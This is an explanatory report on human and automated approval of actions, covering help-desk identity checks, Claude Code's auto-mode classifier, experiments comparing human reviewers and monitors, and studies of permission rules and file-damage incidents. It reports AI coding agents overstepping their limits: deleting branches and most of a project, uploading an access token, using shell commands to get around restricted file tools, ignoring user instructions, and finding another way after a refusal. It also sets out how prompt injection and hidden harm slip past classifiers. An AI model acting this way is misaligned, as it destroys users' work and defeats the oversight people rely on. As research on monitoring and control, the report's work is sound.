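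These rules affect few employees, but one of them may be an administrator who is locked out during a night-time outage that no one else can fix. A spare security key in a safe would solve most such cases, and NIST advises organisations to encourage everyone to keep at least two means of signing in. The stricter rules can still fail if an attacker starts with an ordinary account and uses it to reach a privileged one, or if the list of privileged accounts is too short. The list should include help-desk workers, since they can reset other people's logins.

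### A lost phone and a meeting in ten minutes

At 9:50 a caller rings the help desk on a borrowed phone. She gives the name of an employee in sales and says she has lost her own phone and has a meeting at 10:00. The employee's account normally requires a password and a push prompt. The procedure below is invented but combines the NIST rules with the checks above.

1. The worker directs the caller to a page where she enters her password and reports the loss, and the system suspends the lost phone. NIST asks for only one proof at this point, because leaving a stolen device active usually does more harm than suspending one by mistake. An impostor with the password could inconvenience the real employee this way but would gain no access.
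2. The software checks the account's privileges. If it belonged to an administrator, the telephone route would end here and the worker would book an in-person check. This is an ordinary account, so the call continues.
3. The system asks for a saved recovery code. If the caller has it in her wallet, the code and her password meet the level 2 requirement. She can register another device within minutes, perhaps before the meeting, and the worker doesn't have to approve anything.
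4. She has no saved code. The system won't text her one, because whoever has the lost phone might read it. It sends a code to her recovery contact instead, a colleague she named last year, who must see her in person before passing it on. The colleague doesn't answer.
5. The remaining route is a video call with the caller and her manager, using the manager's number from the staff directory. The caller must show an identity document, and the manager must confirm that he knows her and that she requested the reset. The manager is busy until 10:30.

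It is now 9:58, and the caller is upset. According to NCSC New Zealand, impostors apply pressure by saying the matter is urgent, warning that the boss will be angry, or trying to arouse sympathy, sometimes with a baby crying in the background. A genuine employee about to miss a meeting may sound much the same.

The reset button stays locked until the system has recorded a valid code or a completed video check, whereas at many help desks the worker would now have to decide whether to believe the caller. The worker can't skip a step, call a number she supplies, or make an exception because of the meeting, and a supervisor can't waive the checks. The worker can still add a check or alert the security team if something seems wrong.

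The worker can also help without opening the account, such as by telling the meeting's organiser that the caller may be late and booking the video call for 10:30. If the caller is genuine, she misses the meeting and is probably back at work by 10:45. The system sends notices to all her registered addresses except postal ones and blocks payroll changes until the next day. If the caller is an impostor, she must either give up or fool someone who knows the real employee during a video call.

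An impostor who gives up may call back and try another help-desk worker. But that worker sees the failed attempt in the employee's record, and an impostor who knows the steps still doesn't have the code or the manager's confirmation.

Either the manager or the colleague could still misjudge a request, but the procedure moves the decision from someone who doesn't know the employee and is under time pressure to people more likely to recognise them. It also makes some calls much longer, and Google Cloud advises employers to separate the speed of support from identity checks.

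## Claude Code, 2026: people and a classifier reviewing the same commands

A developer supervising an AI agent may have to answer dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, so she can't give each one the hour that a help desk can spend on a doubtful reset. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tested how well people review such prompts, and whether a classifier (here, a model that allows or blocks each action) would do better. People blocked 13.6% of a set of dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

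The figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that the classifier would replace most approval prompts for many users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. Anthropic therefore had a product decision to defend, and it produced most of the evidence about that decision.

### What Claude Code asks its users to approve

Claude Code reads and edits the files in a developer's project and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* describes several settings for how often the agent must ask permission. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it studies the project and proposes a plan, and it normally can't edit the code until the user approves. Bypass mode removes nearly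 all permission prompts, and auto mode sends most of them to the classifier instead of the user.

The prompts exist partly to catch agents overreaching. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, lists cases from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

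### Approval rates and standing permissions

Users accepted 93% of the prompts according to the March post and 97% according to the August one. They rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Anthropic infers that many people click yes by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. If 3 in every 100 proposed commands should be refused, a perfect reviewer also approves 97%. In Anthropic's own test on ordinary work, the classifier allowed an even higher share of actions, 99.6%, and boredom can't explain that rate. Judging the users would require knowing how many of the commands they approved were bad, which the usage data don't include. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, since the agent may have improved or Anthropic may have counted differently.

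The comparison with plans shows that users don't accept everything Claude Code proposes. But a plan involves design choices that people often disagree about, and users normally ask for changes to a plan by rejecting it. A command that runs the project's tests gives them little to object to.

Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives an agent nearly the same freedom. About 62% had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Some of these users may have had good reasons, because an agent confined to a disposable copy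 of a project can do little harm. The others had chosen in advance not to review many commands.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval and that the share rises as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent somewhat more often. They may be moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

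The approval rate doesn't show how closely people review what they approve. In an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

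Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't noticeably more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

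Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid survey platform, so their percentages don't describe all developers, and respondents may misjudge their own habits. But respondents have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness, so the survey supports the claim that many approvals involve little scrutiny better than the 97% figure does.

Even close scrutiny can't make up for an uninformative prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. A few reports fall into both groups.

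### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how well people review prompts, researchers need to know which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study, rather than on their own projects. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, not which behaviour was being tested.

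Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command caused no damage. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

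| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this kind of decline, which resembles the one Vance and colleagues found over three weeks among students choosing apps.

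The decline may have another cause, though. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. People who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Fatigue within the session explains little of the gap between people and the classifier. If the testers had kept up their early rate of 17% throughout, they would have blocked about 179 commands, or 36 more than they did, while the classifier blocked 794 more. Even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so a break every 50 prompts would have left most of the problem in place. They may have already had the habit of approving prompts, since professional testers have probably clicked through thousands of them in other software.

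The volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did much better, refusing 45% of the unsafe requests even with a conventional prompt, but their only task was to judge requests. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding job in which nearly every prompt was harmless, which is much closer to how people use an agent.

### Doubts about the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in letting it run longer. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories on the company's website, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The August post doesn't list the dangerous commands or say how the company chose them. A classifier that judges text is well suited to catching obviously dangerous commands, but real mistakes are often harder to recognise.

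The testers also worked in an artificial project, so they lost nothing by approving a harmful command, whereas a developer could lose her own database. They may also have assumed that the environment was safe. This probably lowered the human score, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have raised it. The participants' background isn't entirely clear either, because the post calls them testers, while the caption of its chart, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers.

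These doubts are more about the size of the gap than its direction. Even if developers with a real stake caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would block about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

A harder problem is that the experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100% despite being useless. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier would have blocked in these sessions, so readers have to consider the 89% alongside the false-alarm rates from other tests.

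No outside group seems to have repeated the experiment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) states that no earlier study had looked at how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests from coding agents. The survey by Wu and colleagues supports the general finding that people often approve without looking closely, but it can't confirm the 13.6% catch rate.

### Adding a person after the classifier

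Having a person check the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the number blocked in this experiment from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The gain is small partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes were unrelated, people would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, but they caught 6 (5.2%). Perhaps the danger in those commands was hard to see from the text alone. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so one or two difficult ones that many testers saw could also explain the pattern.

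The extra check would also take a lot of human effort. If each session contained 50 prompts and the classifier allowed nearly all of them, a person would answer about 52,000 prompts across the 1,053 sessions to catch 6 dangerous commands, or nearly 9,000 prompts for each catch. Real sessions rarely contain a planted danger, so each catch would take even more prompts. The person might also check less carefully after learning that a classifier had already approved the command. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else.

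A human check could catch more if the person saw fewer requests. At the early-session rate of 17%, people would catch only about 20 of the 116, for a combined rate of roughly 91%. To do much better, the person would need information the classifier lacked, such as what the command would change.

### How the classifier decides

Auto mode handles an action in up to four steps:

1. Claude Code lets most read-only actions and file edits inside the project folder proceed without consulting the classifier. The developer can review and undo those edits with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code. The user's own permission rules also apply, except for very broad ones, such as a rule allowing any Python program.
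2. The classifier considers almost everything else, including most shell commands and web requests. In the first stage it answers only yes or no, without writing out any reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the first stage blocks the action, the classifier considers the same information again. This time it reasons step by step before deciding.
4. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

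The two stages save time and money because most actions pass the quick first check, and only the few that look suspicious need the slower reasoning.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier reads, so that it judges only the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. An agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user has already agreed to it, and a reviewer who read this might believe it, much as a help-desk worker might believe a caller's story.

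It also removes the results of the agent's earlier actions, such as the contents of files and web pages. An attacker can hide instructions in this material, which is called prompt injection, and removing it keeps those instructions from reaching the classifier. The agent still reads the material, so a separate filter scans it as it comes in and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to take over the agent.

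Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When given the agent's explanations and the results, the classifier did worse on cases of overreach. When given neither of those nor the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Leaving material out makes some commands harder for the classifier to judge. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

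### Errors on ordinary work and on real overreach

In March, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions: ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, cases of overreach from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, and data leaks that Anthropic generated for the test.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked |
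| 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage cuts mistaken blocks from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this because constant false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% means that a session of 100 actions has about a 33% chance of at least one mistaken block. A mistaken block is usually a small nuisance, because the agent tries something else. Vorwerck reports that roughly 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. She presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

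The 17% is about 9 of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 are in the set only because an employee refused them, so people working on their own projects do catch some overreach.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). The classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, even though the request didn't cover anything that destructive.

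The current documentation sets a stricter standard for consent. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. The classifier also treats a user's limits, such as "don't push", as grounds for blocking, but it can lose them if shortening a long session removes the message that stated them. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

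The March error rates are for the classifier running on the model Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic has not published a new miss rate for real overreach.

### Harder tests by outside researchers

The classifier did much worse on deliberately ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. They judged 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority.

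Part of the reason was that 36.8% of actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier. When the usual command wasn't available, the agents often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the requests they tested were much harder than ordinary work. Their results show how strongly a catch rate depends on the commands in the test.

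A command can also be dangerous because of something outside its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a common command that clears out old build files and rebuilds the program. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it can remove only the old build files in one project but delete the source code and its history in another.

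These researchers ran auto mode with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so they tested its design more than the product customers use. Of 682 tasks with a built-in hazard, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. Of 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. The comparison is rough because the runs without approval used different surrounding software, but auto mode clearly did little against hidden harm.

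The researchers' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. It then gives the reviewing model a short report of the effects, such as which files changed and whether the command tried to connect to the internet. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, with the same agent and reviewing model, the share of the 102 tasks that resulted in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

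Stricter review worked much less well without this report of the command's effects. The researchers paired each dangerous task with a harmless version that had the same request and command. Their reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions when it saw only the conversation and the command, but 1.0% when it also saw the effects. A person who reads the same command without seeing its effects has the same problem, however alert she is.

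Caper can't undo effects outside the isolated copy, such as a message already sent, so it has to block or simulate network access during the trial run. Malicious software might also detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it ends.

### Tests against deliberate attacks

Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

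A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission prompts and the classifier both turned off, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the classifier adds.

Willison, a software developer who has long warned about prompt injection, agrees that asking people to confirm every step doesn't keep them safe, but he would like more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He describes a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to run a helper program before the tests. This looks like normal preparation, but the helper steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it, and he prefers to run agents where they can't reach data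 or tools they could use to cause harm.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting records from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

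This evidence is weaker than the experiment's. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall, and the safety systems may flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had already advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes systems, so people who followed the advice would have put their riskiest work in the manual group. But the gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic checked, so work on live systems is less likely to explain all of it.

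### The rollout and the remaining human checks

Auto mode began as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, although users who had already chosen another default could keep it. According to a 22 October update to the August post, most of Anthropic's other Claude apps would follow the next week on the same plans. On 12 November, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed that interactive sessions now started in auto mode on every plan.

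Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including unattended automated runs and sessions in organisations that use the settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Nobody can answer a prompt during an unattended run, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged approval in advance.

Anthropic still recommends that people, not the classifier, review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). It warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". In March it wrote that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

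Some customers limit auto mode in similar ways. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production systems. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, does the same when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

This advice doesn't necessarily contradict an experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, because the conditions were different. The testers were working on an artificial project and had no particular reason to expect a dangerous command. The Gusto engineer works in bursts of about twenty minutes, knows the systems, and has chosen to check this job because a mistake could do serious harm.

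## A 2026 experiment with standing permission rules

A standing permission rule lets people decide once, in advance, instead of answering the same kind of prompt repeatedly. The software applies that decision to every later action of the same kind. Someone who has forbidden deletions, for example, never has to answer a prompt about one.

Claude Code already has such rules. Anthropic describes three types: allow rules let the agent use a tool without approval, ask rules prompt the user each time, and deny rules block the tool. Claude Code checks deny rules first and ask rules next, so a broad permission doesn't override a specific ban.

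Other developers and researchers have designed many variations. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions and compared them with five commercial agents. They found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between academic proposals and commercial products.

Rules about tools and commands suit programmers, who know what the tools do. People who use an agent for email and travel need rules about things they recognise, such as spending money. Yan (2026) tested such rules in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The people who wrote rules allowed more overreach than the people who answered a prompt for every action.

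### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan recruited US residents through the research platform UserTesting on 4 and 5 August 2026, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and paid each participant $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. Of the 121 people who finished, 113 remained after Yan applied exclusion rules set in advance.

Each participant supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. All participants saw the same plain description of each action, but they had different ways of controlling the assistant:

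- **Per-action approval (34 people).** The participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automated review (44 people).** A model let 8 actions run and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach.
- **Own rules (35 people).** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

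Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, the automated review could not block anything, so people made most of the decisions about overreach in all three groups. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three required actions, including the ride to the airport.

### Less protection and no clear saving of time

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
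|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), allowing about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review did (3.2 to 25.8), allowing about one more such action per person. Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

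The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But total time fell by an estimated 12.9 seconds only, with a confidence interval running from a decrease of 46.3 seconds to an increase of 20.6. Writing the rules took up much of the time saved by having fewer prompts, about 31 seconds per person by subtraction. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use, since people write the rules only once. That seems plausible, but a one-day simulation can't confirm it.

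Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably. People who write their own rules may therefore not notice that they are letting more through.

### Most of the rules were "ask"

Of the 140 rules the 35 people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories, so they neither allowed nor refused anything in advance.

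Across the 35 participants, the assistant attempted 245 acts of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules prompted participants about the other 199, and they approved 133. In total, 148 of the 245 acts went through.

The few decisive rules worked reasonably well, stopping 31 of the 46 acts of overreach they covered (67%), though ten people who had barred access to private information accounted for 20 of those 31. If participants had refused the other 199 acts at the same rate as the per-action group, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, roughly the same as that group. The protection was therefore weaker mainly because of how people answered their prompts.

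The higher approval rate appeared for every one of the seven actions:

| Overreach | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
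| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All prompts about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, whether or not the participant welcomed it, so an approval was not necessarily a mistake. Most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport, and some may have wanted the insurance. The approvals for reading private messages or permanently deleting a work record are harder to explain as preferences.

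Some participants also approved kinds of actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant with an "ask" rule received a prompt to approve a kind of overreach they had said the assistant should never commit. Participants approved 24 of these requests. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or just gone along with the request.

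### Why people avoided a firm rule

The four categories were broad, so "ask" was often a sensible choice. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass and the insurance, but also the ride to the airport. An "allow" rule would have let the assistant buy all three. Participants' "never" rules blocked 11 required actions in the experiment.

But broad categories don't fully explain why participants chose "ask". For private information, 23 of the 35 chose it, even though both actions of that kind were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and someone who expects to need an exception someday has a reason not to choose "never".

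Answers to the earlier questions also suggest some reluctance to commit. Each category had two example actions. In 22 cases, a participant answered "do it automatically" to both or "never" to both, but participants chose the matching rule in only 11 of those cases and chose "ask" in ten.

Yan suggests showing people, before they choose "ask", which actions would trigger prompts and how often. The software could also propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, it could start a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Yan did not test these designs.

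### Why the experiment can't isolate one cause

The people who wrote rules differed from the others in several ways. They made some decisions earlier, thought about whole categories, saw fewer prompts than the per-action group, and knew the rules were their own. The experiment compares three complete designs, so it can't show which of these differences made people approve more.

Part of the difference in approval rates comes from who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for private information received no prompts about it, so their likely refusals are missing from the last column of the table. If everyone who did not receive a prompt would have refused it, the approval rate among people with their own rules would fall from 67% to 54%, still well above the 40% in the per-action group. This selection effect can therefore explain at most about half of the gap.

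Approval fatigue isn't a good explanation either, because the per-action group answered more prompts and refused more overreach. People with their own rules also spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 for the per-action group, although that group's average includes easy decisions such as adding the trip to a calendar. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risks, but this is a guess because Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

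The groups also may not be comparable, because Yan didn't assign everyone at random. The software randomly assigned the first 100 people, and 94 remained after exclusions: 34 with per-action approval, 44 with automated review, and only 16 with their own rules. Yan then recruited more people solely for the rules group, which brought it to 35, and these later participants might have differed from the earlier ones.

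To check this, Yan repeated the analysis with only the original 94 participants. The differences were slightly larger, so the later recruitment did not create the result. People with their own rules blocked 25.0 points less than the per-action group (9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than the automated-review group (4.4 to 33.5).

It doesn't remove a possible problem with the first group, however. A split of 34, 44 and 16 would be unusual if participants were equally likely to be assigned to each condition. Some people may have quit when they reached the extra step of writing rules, and the analysis covers only those who finished. If cautious people were more likely to quit, the remaining group would have approved more from the start. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers hardly changed the difference in approval between the rules group and the automated-review group, which is somewhat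 reassuring.

As in Anthropic's experiment, participants had nothing real to lose, so they may have approved more than they would with their own accounts. This applied to all three groups, so it affects the absolute percentages more than the comparison between groups.

### Turning a rule into a block

Yan assigned the experiment's action categories by hand, so the software never had to work out which category an action belonged to. A real agent uses tools from many suppliers, so something has to determine which tools spend money or delete files.

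Yan built a program that gives this job to a language model, which reads each tool's name and description. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program missed 14% of the tools a rule should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have left alone. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The model also gave inconsistent answers about ambiguous tools. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

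A limit tied to one task can be more precise than a broad category. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that records where the data in each file came from and checks every consequential action against the limits the user set for the task. It blocks actions that violate those limits, or that it lacks the evidence to judge, without asking anyone. For one agent, the monitor cut the share of test cases with unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, but interfered slightly with legitimate work. The test involved no human reviewers, and the limits were clear enough for software to check, such as sending only summary totals.

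### What software practitioners say they do

Yan's participants had no software background, and people who use agents at work might choose differently. Many Claude Code users, by contrast, have written very broad allow rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* offers some insight into how such people think about permissions, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115.

The researchers found the interviewees largely through their professional network, and half worked in Sweden. They advertised the survey through industry contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and other social networks, and asked interviewees to share it. Nobody received payment. The 107 respondents who had noticed permission requests, or weren't sure whether they had, answered the questions about those requests.

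Some practitioners (22.4%) also preferred "ask", refusing to give blanket permission and wanting a prompt each time. But only 47.7% of practitioners said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

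In the survey, 61.7% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it administrator access to the machine. About half set some limits before the agent started, for example in its configuration. And 56.1% wanted finer controls than their tools offered, which supports Yan's suspicion that broad categories discourage people from making firm rules.

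Even refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what the user meant to prevent. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit he had meant to set. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others as well. A rule against an action can therefore leave the agent other ways to reach the same outcome, and a rule granting access to a folder doesn't restrict the agent to the assigned task.

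The interviews also reveal a problem with software that proposes rules based on past approvals. Several people approved familiar requests out of habit or because they were in a hurry. If the software treats those approvals as preferences, it may propose a permanent rule based on a careless habit. Yan's version would ask the user to confirm each proposed rule, which adds another approval prompt.

These findings rely on people's descriptions of their own behaviour, which aren't always consistent. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully. The volunteers may also have had unusually strong views about agents. The study can't show how many bad requests they approved. Almost a third said they watched an agent less closely after it had worked reliably, but the study also can't show whether people became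 less careful because of fatigue or because the agent had earned their trust.

### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints are better evidence of what happens when permissions fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents misused their file access or could have done so. The researchers took 205 of them from GitHub, where developers report software faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

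User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In one case, an agent repeatedly deleted configuration files and the user approved each deletion without reading the prompt.

Rules that did not fit the work contributed to 130. Permissive rules let agents overwrite credentials or discard unsaved work, while strict ones interfered with work until users switched them off. One person disabled deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

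Other rules failed because they covered only one way of doing something. In 77 reports, agents used shell commands to get around restrictions on their built-in file tools. For example, an agent that could not open a file with its reading tool could display the contents with a shell command. Instructions in ordinary language were weaker still. Agents ignored them in 38 reports, and in 28 the instructions had dropped out of the agent's working memory during a long session.

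The counts don't measure how often any of this happens. People publicly report damage that they notice and consider serious or strange enough to describe, and they rarely report prompts that worked. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the others described possible attacks or weaknesses. Labelling the reports also required judgement. An agent drafted the labels for most of them, and the researchers reviewed its work. A report could have several causes, so the count of 105 doesn't mean that better review would have prevented 105 incidents.

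The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that attaches rules to files and folders rather than to commands, so a ban on reading a password file applies however the agent tries to read it. Users don't have to write every rule in advance, because YoloFS can pause the agent when it reaches a file that no rule covers and ask the user about that file. The user can make the answer permanent. YoloFS also keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them.

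On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. A script answered every prompt by allowing the action, so the test shows that people would see fewer prompts, but not that they would answer them well. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent 11 tasks with hidden damage, such as a deployment script that also deleted the source code. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks but accepted the changes as normal in the other 3, leaving the user's final review as the only check.

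## A model of a reviewer whose attention runs out

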